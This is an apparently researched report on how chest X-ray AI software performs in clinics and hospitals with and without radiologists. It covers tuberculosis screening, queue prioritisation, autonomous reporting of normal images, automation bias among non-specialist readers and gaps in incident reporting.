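The physician saw nothing wrong in 184 of the 387 X-rays that the radiographers had called abnormal, and found an abnormality in 81 that they had called normal. The abnormality was an enlarged heart in 70 of these 81. No radiologist settled the disagreements, so the physician was not necessarily right.

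The physician agreed with qXR more often when it reported a specific finding. When it reported an enlarged heart, the physician agreed in 109 of 118 cases. But qXR also labelled 102 X-rays only as "abnormal", because it had found something that did not fit its other categories. The physician called 45 of these normal. The other 57 included 19 with signs of chronic lung disease, 16 with an enlarged heart, seven with pneumonia, six with old tuberculosis, five with fluid around the lungs and four with possible active tuberculosis.

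Even a specific label, such as an enlarged heart, may be a poor guide to disease. Twabi and colleagues cite a review in which X-rays showed an enlarged heart in 83% of patients whose left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, was an abnormal size, but also in 58% of those whose ventricle was normal. If the physician's readings are representative, about 2,300 of the people whom the radiographers cleared in Blantyre had an enlarged heart on their X-ray. Referring all of them for a heart scan would probably overwhelm the local hospital, and many would have nothing wrong.

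### Nine months after a high score

Ruperez, Busang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*, followed up people with a high score but no confirmed tuberculosis. In four communities in Zambia and South Africa, 333 of the people who needed a sputum test scored 70 or more on an older version of CAD4TB. Laboratory tests did not confirm the disease in 254 of them. The researchers re-examined 162 of these 254 after a median of nine months. Most of the others had moved away or were not at home.

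By then, 64 of the 162 had improved. Another 70 had tuberculosis symptoms or an X-ray score that had risen or stayed very high, and 28 fell in between. Ten had developed tuberculosis by the researchers' definition. Five of these tested positive at the visit, and the other five had started treatment in the meantime, perhaps without a laboratory result. That is about 7% a year, roughly 18 times South Africa's national rate, although most of the participants were Zambian. Some may have had early tuberculosis that the tests missed at the first visit, and others may have caught it later.

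Past tuberculosis explains many of the high scores. About two-thirds of the 162 people said they had had the disease before. But nearly a quarter of the 70 who got worse or stayed abnormal had neither a history of tuberculosis nor a new diagnosis. Two radiologists read other high-scoring X-rays from the wider survey. They most often found fluid, thickening or calcium deposits around the lungs, and enlarged hearts were the next most common finding.

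### What a clinic can do with "abnormal"

The 102 people in Blantyre whose X-rays were classed only as "abnormal" needed different care. Someone with pneumonia needs antibiotics within days, someone with chronic lung disease may need an inhaler, and nearly half of the 102 may have needed nothing. A nurse told only that an X-ray is "abnormal" can't choose between these. Referring everyone is the cautious option, but it sends many healthy people on a long journey, and 40% of those referred in Blantyre did not reach even a tent in their own neighbourhood.

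The nurse can still do some useful checks. At the tent clinic, a nurse measured each patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen before the physician saw them. High blood pressure was the most common diagnosis, in 104 people. Low oxygen or fast breathing would be a good reason to send someone to hospital quickly, whatever the X-ray shows.

The TB TRIAGE+ teams also measured everyone's blood pressure and tested those at higher risk for diabetes, neither of which requires an X-ray. Harkare and colleagues count 3,404 positive results for the two conditions, compared with 72 cases of tuberculosis found by the software. Adding these checks and HIV testing cost about $59 for each extra positive result. The teams referred people who tested positive to a health facility, but high blood pressure or diabetes alone did not qualify anyone for the day-56 follow-up, so nobody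 knows how many of them got treatment.

People with a very high score and a negative sputum test could also come back for another X-ray and sputum test after a few months. Ruperez and colleagues found one new case of tuberculosis for every 16 people they re-examined, while the TB TRIAGE+ team in Lesotho flagged 94 people for each case it found. Return visits look worthwhile, at least for the highest scorers, though the comparison overstates their benefit because five of Ruperez and colleagues' ten new patients had already started treatment before the researchers came back.

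A radiologist elsewhere could read the X-rays that remain unexplained. In TB TRIAGE+, the software flagged about 4,500 people in two years, or around 45 a week across both countries. Only about nine a week scored above the highest threshold, which sent people straight to a sputum test in the combined approach. One radiologist could read that many images in a small part of a working week, if the teams had a good enough connection to send them. This would help people with a high score, but not someone like the woman with the abnormal blood vessels, whose score was low.

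Her case also shows that a correct reading is not enough to get a patient treated. The radiologist in Basel had seen the problem, and the patient said someone had explained the X-ray to her, but she remembered only that she did not have tuberculosis or COVID-19. Her cough went away, and she did not seek further treatment.

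## Hospitals that have radiologists: sorting the queue and signing off normal X-rays

In hospitals that have radiologists, researchers can compare software with an expert's report on every image, which a village screening team can't do. Researchers have used these hospitals to test software that reorders the queue and software that signs off normal X-rays.

### Moving suspicious X-rays forward

In England, a patient with possible lung cancer often has a chest X-ray first, then a CT scan if the X-ray looks suspicious. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of whether AI could shorten the wait for a diagnosis. From July 2023 to December 2024, five NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, used Qure.ai's qXR on 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested for adults.

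The researchers randomised days instead of patients. On some weekdays, the software alerted the radiology department whenever it flagged an X-ray as suspicious, so that staff could report on it immediately. On other days, flagged X-rays kept their place in the queue. The radiologist or specially trained radiographer who wrote the report could see the software's marks throughout the trial, so the only planned difference was the order of the queue.

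| Median time from X-ray | With AI ordering | Without AI ordering |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly. Cancers were also at similar stages in the two groups when doctors diagnosed them. (The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many of the 13,347 scans had nothing to do with the original X-ray.)

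The 558 cancers were enough to estimate the effect on time to diagnosis fairly closely. The average time with AI ordering was 0.98 times the average without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16). AI ordering could still shorten the wait by a few days, but not by half.

The reason is that AI ordering brought the typical report forward by only 13 hours, about 1% of a 46-day wait. Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. Only 477 scans in the trial took place within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

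The earlier English trial comparing radiographers' reports with radiologists', run by some of the same researchers, had a much better result than LungIMPACT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the trial included only 49 cancers. Radiographers reported on X-rays immediately, and patients with suspicious findings could have a CT scan that day. In LungIMPACT, staff could review an X-ray immediately in either group if that was the local practice. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of reordering the queue without otherwise changing how the hospitals worked.

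The comparison suggests that a result is most useful when it arrives before the patient leaves and staff can act on it that day. This matters even more in remote clinics, where patients who leave may not come back.

The typical report in the LungIMPACT hospitals took only two days even without sorting, so LungIMPACT doesn't show that sorting is useless where waits are longer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK that have waited more than 30 days for a report. A teleradiologist who serves dozens of rural clinics might have a similar backlog, and moving an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung to the front could save a life. In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026), staff at the five LungIMPACT sites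 also said that the usefulness of sorting depended on the local workload.

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a pilot at a clinic in Singapore where family doctors can act immediately on X-rays that Lunit's software classifies as normal. A radiologist reports on those by the next day and on the abnormal ones the same day. If the software wrongly clears a patient, the radiologist can correct the mistake within about a day. A clinic without a radiologist could let its doctors act just as quickly, but nobody would check the X-rays the next day.

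### Where the software and the readers disagreed

Because readers in both groups saw the software's marks, LungIMPACT can't show whether AI helped them find more cancers. But the researchers also compared the software's result with the reader's report for every patient who turned out to have lung cancer:

| Software's result | Reader's report | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
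|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The software classed 55 of these 558 X-rays as normal (10%), and the readers classed 86 as normal (15%). Woznitza and colleagues counted an X-ray as abnormal if it had any finding, so some of the "abnormal" results may have been for an enlarged heart and not for the tumour. The software's lower figure is therefore weak evidence for letting it read alone.

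If the hospitals had relied on the software alone, the 22 patients whom only the reader flagged would have had a normal result. Some might have waited months for a diagnosis, as patients did when neither the software nor the reader flagged anything. The 53 patients whom only the software flagged might have been diagnosed sooner if someone had acted on its marks.

Acting on every mark would have created a lot of work. The software and the reader disagreed about 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which includes the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

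The software often raised false alarms about nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. In the disputed X-rays, it was right about a nodule 1,306 times and wrong 5,783 times, which is about 62 false alarms for every 1,000 X-rays in the trial. Readers said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. A nurse would find this much harder, and the nearest CT scanner might be a day's journey away.

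Readers also had information that the software lacked. A consultant radiologist told Stavropoulou and colleagues that the tool was "just saying there's a blob there", while a radiologist also considers the patient's age, ethnicity and symptoms.

### ChestLink and its three stages

ChestLink is designed to take some X-rays out of the queue. It was the first product with European certification to report on chest X-rays without a doctor. It issues a final report only if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves the rest to a radiologist. The Swedish medical imaging firm Sectra bought ChestLink's maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026).

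Oxipit gives two reasons for limiting ChestLink to normal X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they use the patient's medical history, which the software doesn't have. ChestLink also works only on frontal X-rays of adults who can stand with their chest against the detector, which excludes children and patients too ill to get out of bed.

The company recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. The hospital first runs it on past X-rays to estimate how many it could sign off. The software then drafts reports on new X-rays while staff from the hospital and the company monitor them. In the third stage, it issues final reports by itself.

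A clinic without a radiologist would struggle to follow this plan. It could run ChestLink on its old X-rays and count how many the software would have signed off, but if nobody had reported on them, it couldn't tell how many of those were normal. It would have to pay radiologists elsewhere to read a sample.

Even hospitals with radiologists have moved slowly. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands started working with Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, in 2018. They first tried to automate complete reports, but found this premature and switched to separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, tests on about 20,000 X-rays showed that ChestLink could sign off 15% to 20% of them. But a doctor at Leiden still has to approve every result, partly for legal reasons. According to Oxipit (2025), the Vestre Viken health trust in Norway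 announced a pilot in June 2025 and planned wider use only if the evaluation went well.

The time saved would be useful but modest. Leiden takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, and each takes three to four minutes to read. Signing off 15% to 20% of them would save 36 to 80 minutes of reading a day.

### How often a "normal" report is wrong

Three studies compared software of this kind with radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) ran ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays from health centres in Oulu, Finland, and analysed 9,579 of them. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) ran another product, Annalise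 CXR Enterprise, for a year at five NHS hospital sites. In this silent trial, the software processed real patients' images but its results did not affect their care.

| | Denmark | Finland | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 1,529 | 9,579 | 63,083 |
| Sensitivity for abnormal X-rays | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97% |
| Specificity | 28.0% | 36.4% | 35% |
| X-rays the software called normal | 130 (8.5%) | 1,701 (17.8%) | 12,422 (19.7%) |
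| Important misses among these | 1 (0.8%) | 9 (0.5%) | 31 (0.25%) |

The last row is a rough comparison because each team defined an important miss differently. The Danish figure counts only critical findings, while the Finnish one includes slightly enlarged hearts.

In the Danish study, three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal, counting even minor changes. By this standard, ten of the 130 X-rays that the software classified as normal were abnormal, or about one in 13. The error rate was this high despite the software's 99.1% sensitivity because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. The hospitals' original reports were much less sensitive, at 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. Some of the difference may be because radiologists left trivial findings out of their reports.

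In a later study, Plesner's team found that the software's mistakes were more serious on average than the radiologists', even though it missed fewer critical findings. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner suggests that radiologists avoid some serious errors because they know why the patient came. He concludes that software needs to be more sensitive than a radiologist to issue normal reports without lowering the standard of care.

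The Finnish result depends heavily on a second reading. Radiologists had originally reported something abnormal in 156 of the X-rays that ChestLink called normal. Two senior radiologists reread these and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant or mistaken. Without this step, ChestLink's sensitivity would have been about 97%, and about 9% of its normal results would have counted as wrong.

Many of the dismissals were sensible. A healed rib fracture, for example, needs no treatment. But the two radiologists re-read only X-rays that the software had called normal and the first radiologist had called abnormal, so the second reading could only improve the software's results. They also classed any finding visible only from the side as insignificant, because ChestLink could analyse only frontal images at the time. One of the study's five authors worked for Oxipit.

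The nine remaining misses were four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint patches that might have been pneumonia and one small collection of fluid. Keski-Filppula and colleagues call the effect on patients' safety negligible, partly because doctors base treatment for pneumonia mostly on the patient's condition. They also expect doctors to be able to ask a radiologist to read an X-ray that the software has signed off, which doctors in a clinic without radiologists could not do.

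The UK trial is more than six times the size of the Finnish study and probably gives a better idea of performance in everyday use. Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses out of all 63,083 X-rays, including the 50,661 that the software would have left for a radiologist. For a patient with a "normal" result, the relevant rate is 31 out of 12,422, or about one in 400. Most of these misses were subtle or hidden behind other structures.

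A silent trial like this one puts no patients at risk and tests the software on a hospital's own machines. But no doctor sees the results, so the trial can't show how people would respond to them. It also relies on radiologists' reports for comparison, so if the radiologist and the software both overlook a tumour, the result counts as a correct "normal". The Finnish study has the same weakness because it had no CT scans or later records. In LungIMPACT, the software and the reader had both classed the X-ray as normal for 33 (6%) of the 558 patients with lung cancer.

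Other studies report that software can sign off far more X-rays. The average in the review by Vasilev and colleagues is 42.3%, but individual results range from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies screened the general population and others used hospital patients. Results for one product also may not apply to another. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that, in a comparison of commercial tools for finding lung cancer, the products often flagged different patients.

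### A thousand X-rays, 781 still to read

The Finnish rates show how much work would remain. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays and 600 of them are normal:

| | Signed off by the software | Left for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 600 normal X-rays | 218 | 382 |
| 400 abnormal X-rays | 1 | 399 |
| Total | 219 | 781 |

The radiologists' list is 22% shorter, but about one X-ray is wrongly reported as normal. The time saved is probably less than 22%, because clearly normal X-rays tend to be the quickest to read.

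In a clinic without a radiologist, the other 781 patients have no report. Nearly half of them are healthy, but the software doesn't show which ones. A tuberculosis programme can send everyone it flags for a sputum test, but no single test can sort out patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, cancer or nothing at all.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, as in the earlier tuberculosis example, the software would sign off 520 X-rays, 40 of them wrongly reported as normal, and leave 480 for a reader. Leiden is considering a much smaller reduction in sensitivity and is studying how many more X-rays ChestLink could then sign off.

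ChestLink could still be useful to a remote clinic that has teleradiology. The clinic would send 781 images instead of 1,000, which would help if the connection is slow or the radiologist charges by the image. The clinician would still have to consider the symptoms of the 219 patients whose X-rays ChestLink reported as normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

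They also point out that doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. An old scar may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old but worth investigating in a 20-year-old. If ChestLink treats every old scar as abnormal, it will sign off few X-rays in a region where many people have had tuberculosis. A product that ignores old scars can sign off more, but it may also overlook active disease that resembles them.

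### Checking software that works alone

Hospitals normally look for reporting errors by having radiologists review each other's work. When software signs off an X-ray, there is no radiologist's report to compare with the software's result, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has called normal. This would also help radiologists stay confident about recognising normal X-rays, which they might otherwise see too rarely. Trainees need to see normal X-rays for the same reason.

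A small sample would reveal only a large change in the error rate. A hospital the size of the one in Leiden might let the software sign off 20 X-rays a day, or 7,300 a year. If radiologists re-read one in ten and the error rate was 0.5%, as in Finland, they would find about four errors a year. If the error rate doubled, they would find about seven, but an increase that small could easily be due to chance. A small rural clinic would need to pool its results with those of many other clinics to notice even a serious decline in accuracy.

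Vara, a German maker of breast-screening software, tries to detect such changes through continuous monitoring. In September 2026, it announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist (Vara, 2026). At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The company says no other breast AI has this certification.

Screening is a good place to try this because about 97% of mammograms are normal, by Vara's estimate, and many European programmes have two people read each one. The certification doesn't cover women with symptoms. Each country's screening guidelines will also determine whether its programme can use the software this way.

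The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the main published evidence is about radiologists using Vara's software as an aid, not about the software working alone. In a German study called PRAIM, 119 radiologists read mammograms from 260,739 women with help from the software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the group without AI. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because radiologists still read the mammograms, the study doesn't show how many cancers the software would miss on its own.

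Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in the mammography machines, the share of women called back for more tests, and the number of cancers found. If these figures move outside set limits, the system stops the software from reporting alone and returns every mammogram to radiologists. A clinic without radiologists could copy the monitoring, but if it detected a problem, the clinic would have to send its images elsewhere or go back to relying on its own staff.

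## Clinics and emergency rooms where a non-specialist reads with AI

In many small emergency departments, a general practitioner or nurse reads X-rays with AI software and has no radiologist to ask. This arrangement still replaces the radiologist, but a person makes the final decision. Whether that protects patients depends on how well the person can tell when the software is wrong.

### Fluid under the lung

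*When the Diaphragm Deceives* (Miravent, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old man who came to a small emergency department in southern Portugal after three days of breathlessness. The department has no radiologist on site, and none read his chest X-ray. Lunit's software marked fluid around both lungs, with a score of 97% on the left and 77% on the right. The right side probably scored lower because the fluid there had collected beneath the lung and looked like a raised diaphragm, whereas the fluid on the left had the usual curved upper edge. A radiographer trained in ultrasound then scanned the man's chest and found fluid on both sides.

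Ultrasound is a useful check on an X-ray because it doesn't depend on the same misleading shadows. Fluid shows up as a black band above the diaphragm, and a scan can detect as little as 20 ml. An upright X-ray usually shows nothing until about 200 ml has collected, and can occasionally miss 500 ml.

LuAna, the Brazilian tool, found 80% of cases of fluid around a lung on images from outside its development data and cleared 92% of the other X-rays, according to Bueno da Silva and colleagues. If 100 of 1,000 breathless patients had fluid, it would flag 152 patients, 80 of them correctly. Miravent and colleagues cite pooled figures of 92% sensitivity and 93% specificity for ultrasound. If the two tests' errors are independent, scanning the 152 would confirm 74 of the 80 cases and leave five false alarms, but the 20 patients with fluid whom LuAna missed would never get a scan. Scanning all 1,000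 would find 92 of the 100 cases, with 63 false alarms. If someone on duty can use the ultrasound machine, it makes sense to scan any patient whose symptoms suggest fluid, whatever the software shows.

The ultrasound result also depends on the operator's skill, and the operator may already know what the software found, as the radiographer in Portugal did. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, notes that no experiment has yet tested whether wrong AI suggestions mislead people during a live scan. Ultrasound also checks only some of the software's findings. The software had marked possible scarring at the top of the man's right lung too, but the radiographer scanned only the area around the diaphragm.

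One success can't show how often the software is right. Doctors tend to publish cases that teach something, and a patient whom the software wrongly cleared might never have had the scan that would have exposed the mistake. It is also unclear how much this patient benefited. There was too little fluid on the right to drain, the staff gave him inhaled drugs to open his airways, and he refused a transfer to hospital.

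### How much the software helps

Larger studies give non-specialists the same X-rays with and without AI. In Munich, three doctors training in cardiology, gastroenterology and trauma surgery read 563 X-rays from a university hospital's emergency units, then read them again about a year later with AI. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, compared their answers with those of three experienced radiologists:

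| Finding | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity, held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 71.4% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| Fluid around the lung | 82.0% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| Possible pneumonia | 75.5% | 97.3% | 80.3% |
| Nodules | 58.5% | 89.4% | 77.8% |

These gains are large, but no single doctor achieved them, because the researchers added the three doctors' scores together and fitted smooth curves to the results. The radiologists who set the reference standard had also seen the AI's marks, which may have brought their answers closer to the software's. Three authors worked for Siemens, whose software the study tested.

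Patients too ill to stand have their X-rays taken lying down, which makes a pneumothorax harder to see. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested Fujifilm's software on such X-rays at a Tokyo hospital, using CT scans to confirm who had the condition. The software alone found 61.0% of cases. It found 97.4% of the large ones, which are the most likely to need a chest drain, but only 44.9% of the small ones. Three trainee doctors found 46.8% of cases without the software and 57.3% with it, and their specificity stayed at about 96%.

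A "clear" result from this software therefore can't rule out a small pneumothorax, which can become dangerous if the patient goes on a ventilator. Ultrasound is more sensitive than an X-ray of a patient lying down, although emphysema and some other lung conditions can make its results misleading. The software also raised 19 false alarms, ten of them triggered by skin folds.

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 X-rays online to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye, just over half of them general practitioners. The physicians gave their own reading, then saw the AI's marks and decided whether to order a CT scan. They recognised 54.8% of the subtle pneumothoraces on their own. In 85.0% of the subtle cases, they either recognised the pneumothorax on their own or ordered a CT after seeing the marks. The second figure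 could not be lower than the first, because a correct initial reading still counted if the physician later decided against a scan.

CT orders rose from 8.1% of all readings to 26.7%, mostly for patients who had a pneumothorax. But 30.2% of the paired answers contradicted each other, partly because the survey gave physicians no clear way to report that the AI had prompted a CT. Without those answers, CT orders rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%. Four in five physicians still believed that AI could reduce unnecessary CT scans.

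Every AI result in the Turkish study was correct, so the study can't show what physicians do when the software is wrong. Physicians sometimes disregarded these correct results. Of the 339 times they had answered "no pneumothorax" for subtle cases, they still didn't order a CT in 128 (38%) after the AI marked a pneumothorax. In a clinic without a CT scanner, the doctor would need another way to settle the disagreement, and ultrasound is again the obvious candidate.

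Other studies have found smaller gains than the one in Munich. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* reports on an Australian simulation that Macquarie University ran with 200 emergency doctors. AI improved their diagnoses by 5.9% but their decisions about care by only 3.2%. In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, a study in several countries, inexperienced non-radiologists improved from 68% accuracy to 77%, still below the 81% that experienced radiologists reached without help.

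### When the software is wrong

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm or overlook disease that the software missed. Researchers measure this bias by showing people some incorrect AI results and seeing how their answers change.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a 2025 experiment in which people read X-rays before and after seeing a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct advice (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong advice (9.6 points).

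On these figures, the students would benefit on average from any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time, which is a very low standard. But average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. The students' overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points because they got better at recognising healthy patients, while their accuracy on X-rays that showed disease fell by 3.4 points.

Mammography produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

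| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of correct help. Even so, it is striking that very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

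The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer 93 times, but in 81 of these they had also been wrong without AI. The AI turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times, or in 0.2% of all diagnoses. But pathologists had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so when the AI was wrong, it misled them in at least 31% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly without it.

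The low overall figure thus depends on the AI being right nearly 98% of the time. A clinician using less accurate software would see many more misleading results, and might be less able than a pathologist to resist them.

People and software also make some of the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment without images, compared doctors who saw an AI's suggestions with doctors who did not. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same mistake in 56.9% of consultations and doctors who did not see it made the same mistake in 40.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

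Researchers have tried several ways to reduce automation bias, with mixed results. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe an experiment with 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly protect them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding AI results that were likely to be wrong reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased missed cases. Giving people more time may help. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

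### Can someone who can't read the X-ray check the software?

If a person is an effective check on the software, the two together should do better than the software alone. The Munich study allows this comparison. The figures below give the chance that an X-ray with the finding scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Finding | AI alone | Non-radiologists alone | Non-radiologists with AI | Trainee radiologists with AI |
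|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.971 | 0.846 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.980 | 0.855 | 0.949 | 0.989 |
| Possible pneumonia | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Nodules | 0.938 | 0.723 | 0.890 | 0.860 |

With AI, the non-radiologists did about as well as the software alone for two findings and somewhat worse for the other two. The trainee radiologists did slightly better than the software for three of the four. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the Tokyo results are similar. With AI, the trainee doctors there found 88.9% of the large pneumothoraces, while the software alone found 97.4%. In both studies the doctors did better with the software than without it, but there is little sign that having these doctors read with the software improved on its results alone.

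Overruling the software can do harm too. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear images, covers 499 cases in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's answer, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Junior residents who rejected it were right in just eight of 48 cases. They were clearly poor at recognising which answers to reject, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases, so the result doesn't mean that they should always have deferred to it.

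Experts, too, sometimes disregard correct AI suggestions. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners did so and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

A doctor can still help where the software is known to be weak. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared one emergency physician with the software from the Turkish study. The software was more useful for pneumothorax, nodules and broken ribs, while the physician more often caught fluid within the lungs and partial lung collapse. Acting on any finding either reported would catch more disease but raise more false alarms. The study had only one physician, so a nurse or a newly qualified doctor might not have the same strengths.

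A non-specialist's most useful information may come from outside the image. A nurse who can't see a pneumothorax on an X-ray can still notice that the patient is struggling to breathe, that one side of the chest sounds quiet or that blood oxygen is falling. These signs can show that a "clear" result from the software doesn't fit the patient. Examining the patient helps less with a small tumour in someone who feels healthy, because there may be no signs to find.

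Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite work arguing that a clinician who is present can provide real oversight only if they have the knowledge to question the AI's result, time to think, and the authority and opportunity to overrule it. A general practitioner alone on a night shift has the authority, but may lack both the knowledge and the time.

### LuAna: a trial with general practitioners

Brazil's LuAna trial tests the software with general practitioners and other non-radiologists in working clinics. Its protocol, by Bueno da Silva and colleagues, divides the participating centres into nine groups, one per city. All nine start without AI, and each switches to AI in a randomly chosen month and keeps it until the trial ends. During the changeover in this "stepped-wedge" design, some cities have AI while others don't, which helps to separate the effect of the software from other changes, such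 as a winter rise in pneumonia.

The doctors photograph the X-ray with a phone or capture it from a screen, then record whether they see any of the listed findings. In the months with AI, they record their own reading first, then see the software's scores and heatmap and can revise their answer. This lets the researchers count how often the software turns a wrong reading into a right one and how often it does the reverse. Two chest radiologists, who see neither the doctor's answer nor the AI's, provide the correct reading, and a more senior radiologist settles any disagreement.

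The main outcome is whether the doctor correctly identifies at least one of five findings: pneumothorax, fluid around the lung, partial lung collapse, an enlarged heart, or a pale patch that may be pneumonia. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in correct identification from 67% to 77%. This outcome may be too generous, since a doctor who notices an enlarged heart but misses a pneumothorax could apparently count as correct. The researchers will also analyse each finding separately, which should be more informative.

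False alarms will probably cause doctors more trouble than missed cases, at least for pneumothorax. On outside images, LuAna found every pneumothorax but also flagged 21% of the X-rays without one. If ten of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, it would flag all ten and 208 others. Believing every flag would send many people to hospital unnecessarily, but a doctor who learns to ignore the flags may miss the ten real cases.

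The trial won't show whether patients do better, because the doctors see the AI's results only after deciding on the patient's care, and the researchers don't measure illness or deaths. The radiologists also read every X-ray and alert the clinic if they see something critical, such as a pneumothorax that is compressing the heart. This is a sensible protection, but an ordinary clinic using the software wouldn't have it. Data collection was due to end in September 2026, and the researchers expect to publish results by January 2027.

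### Why so few injuries are on record

No published incident report seems to describe a patient harmed because a non-specialist relied on imaging AI with no radiologist available. That is weak evidence of safety, because the existing reporting systems would probably miss such a case.

Most of the available evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of problems with medical devices. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. Mammography accounted for 69% of the reports, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Radiologists normally read mammograms, so these reports are little evidence of what happens in clinics without radiologists. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers AI devices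 of all types and lists 489 adverse events involving 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death.

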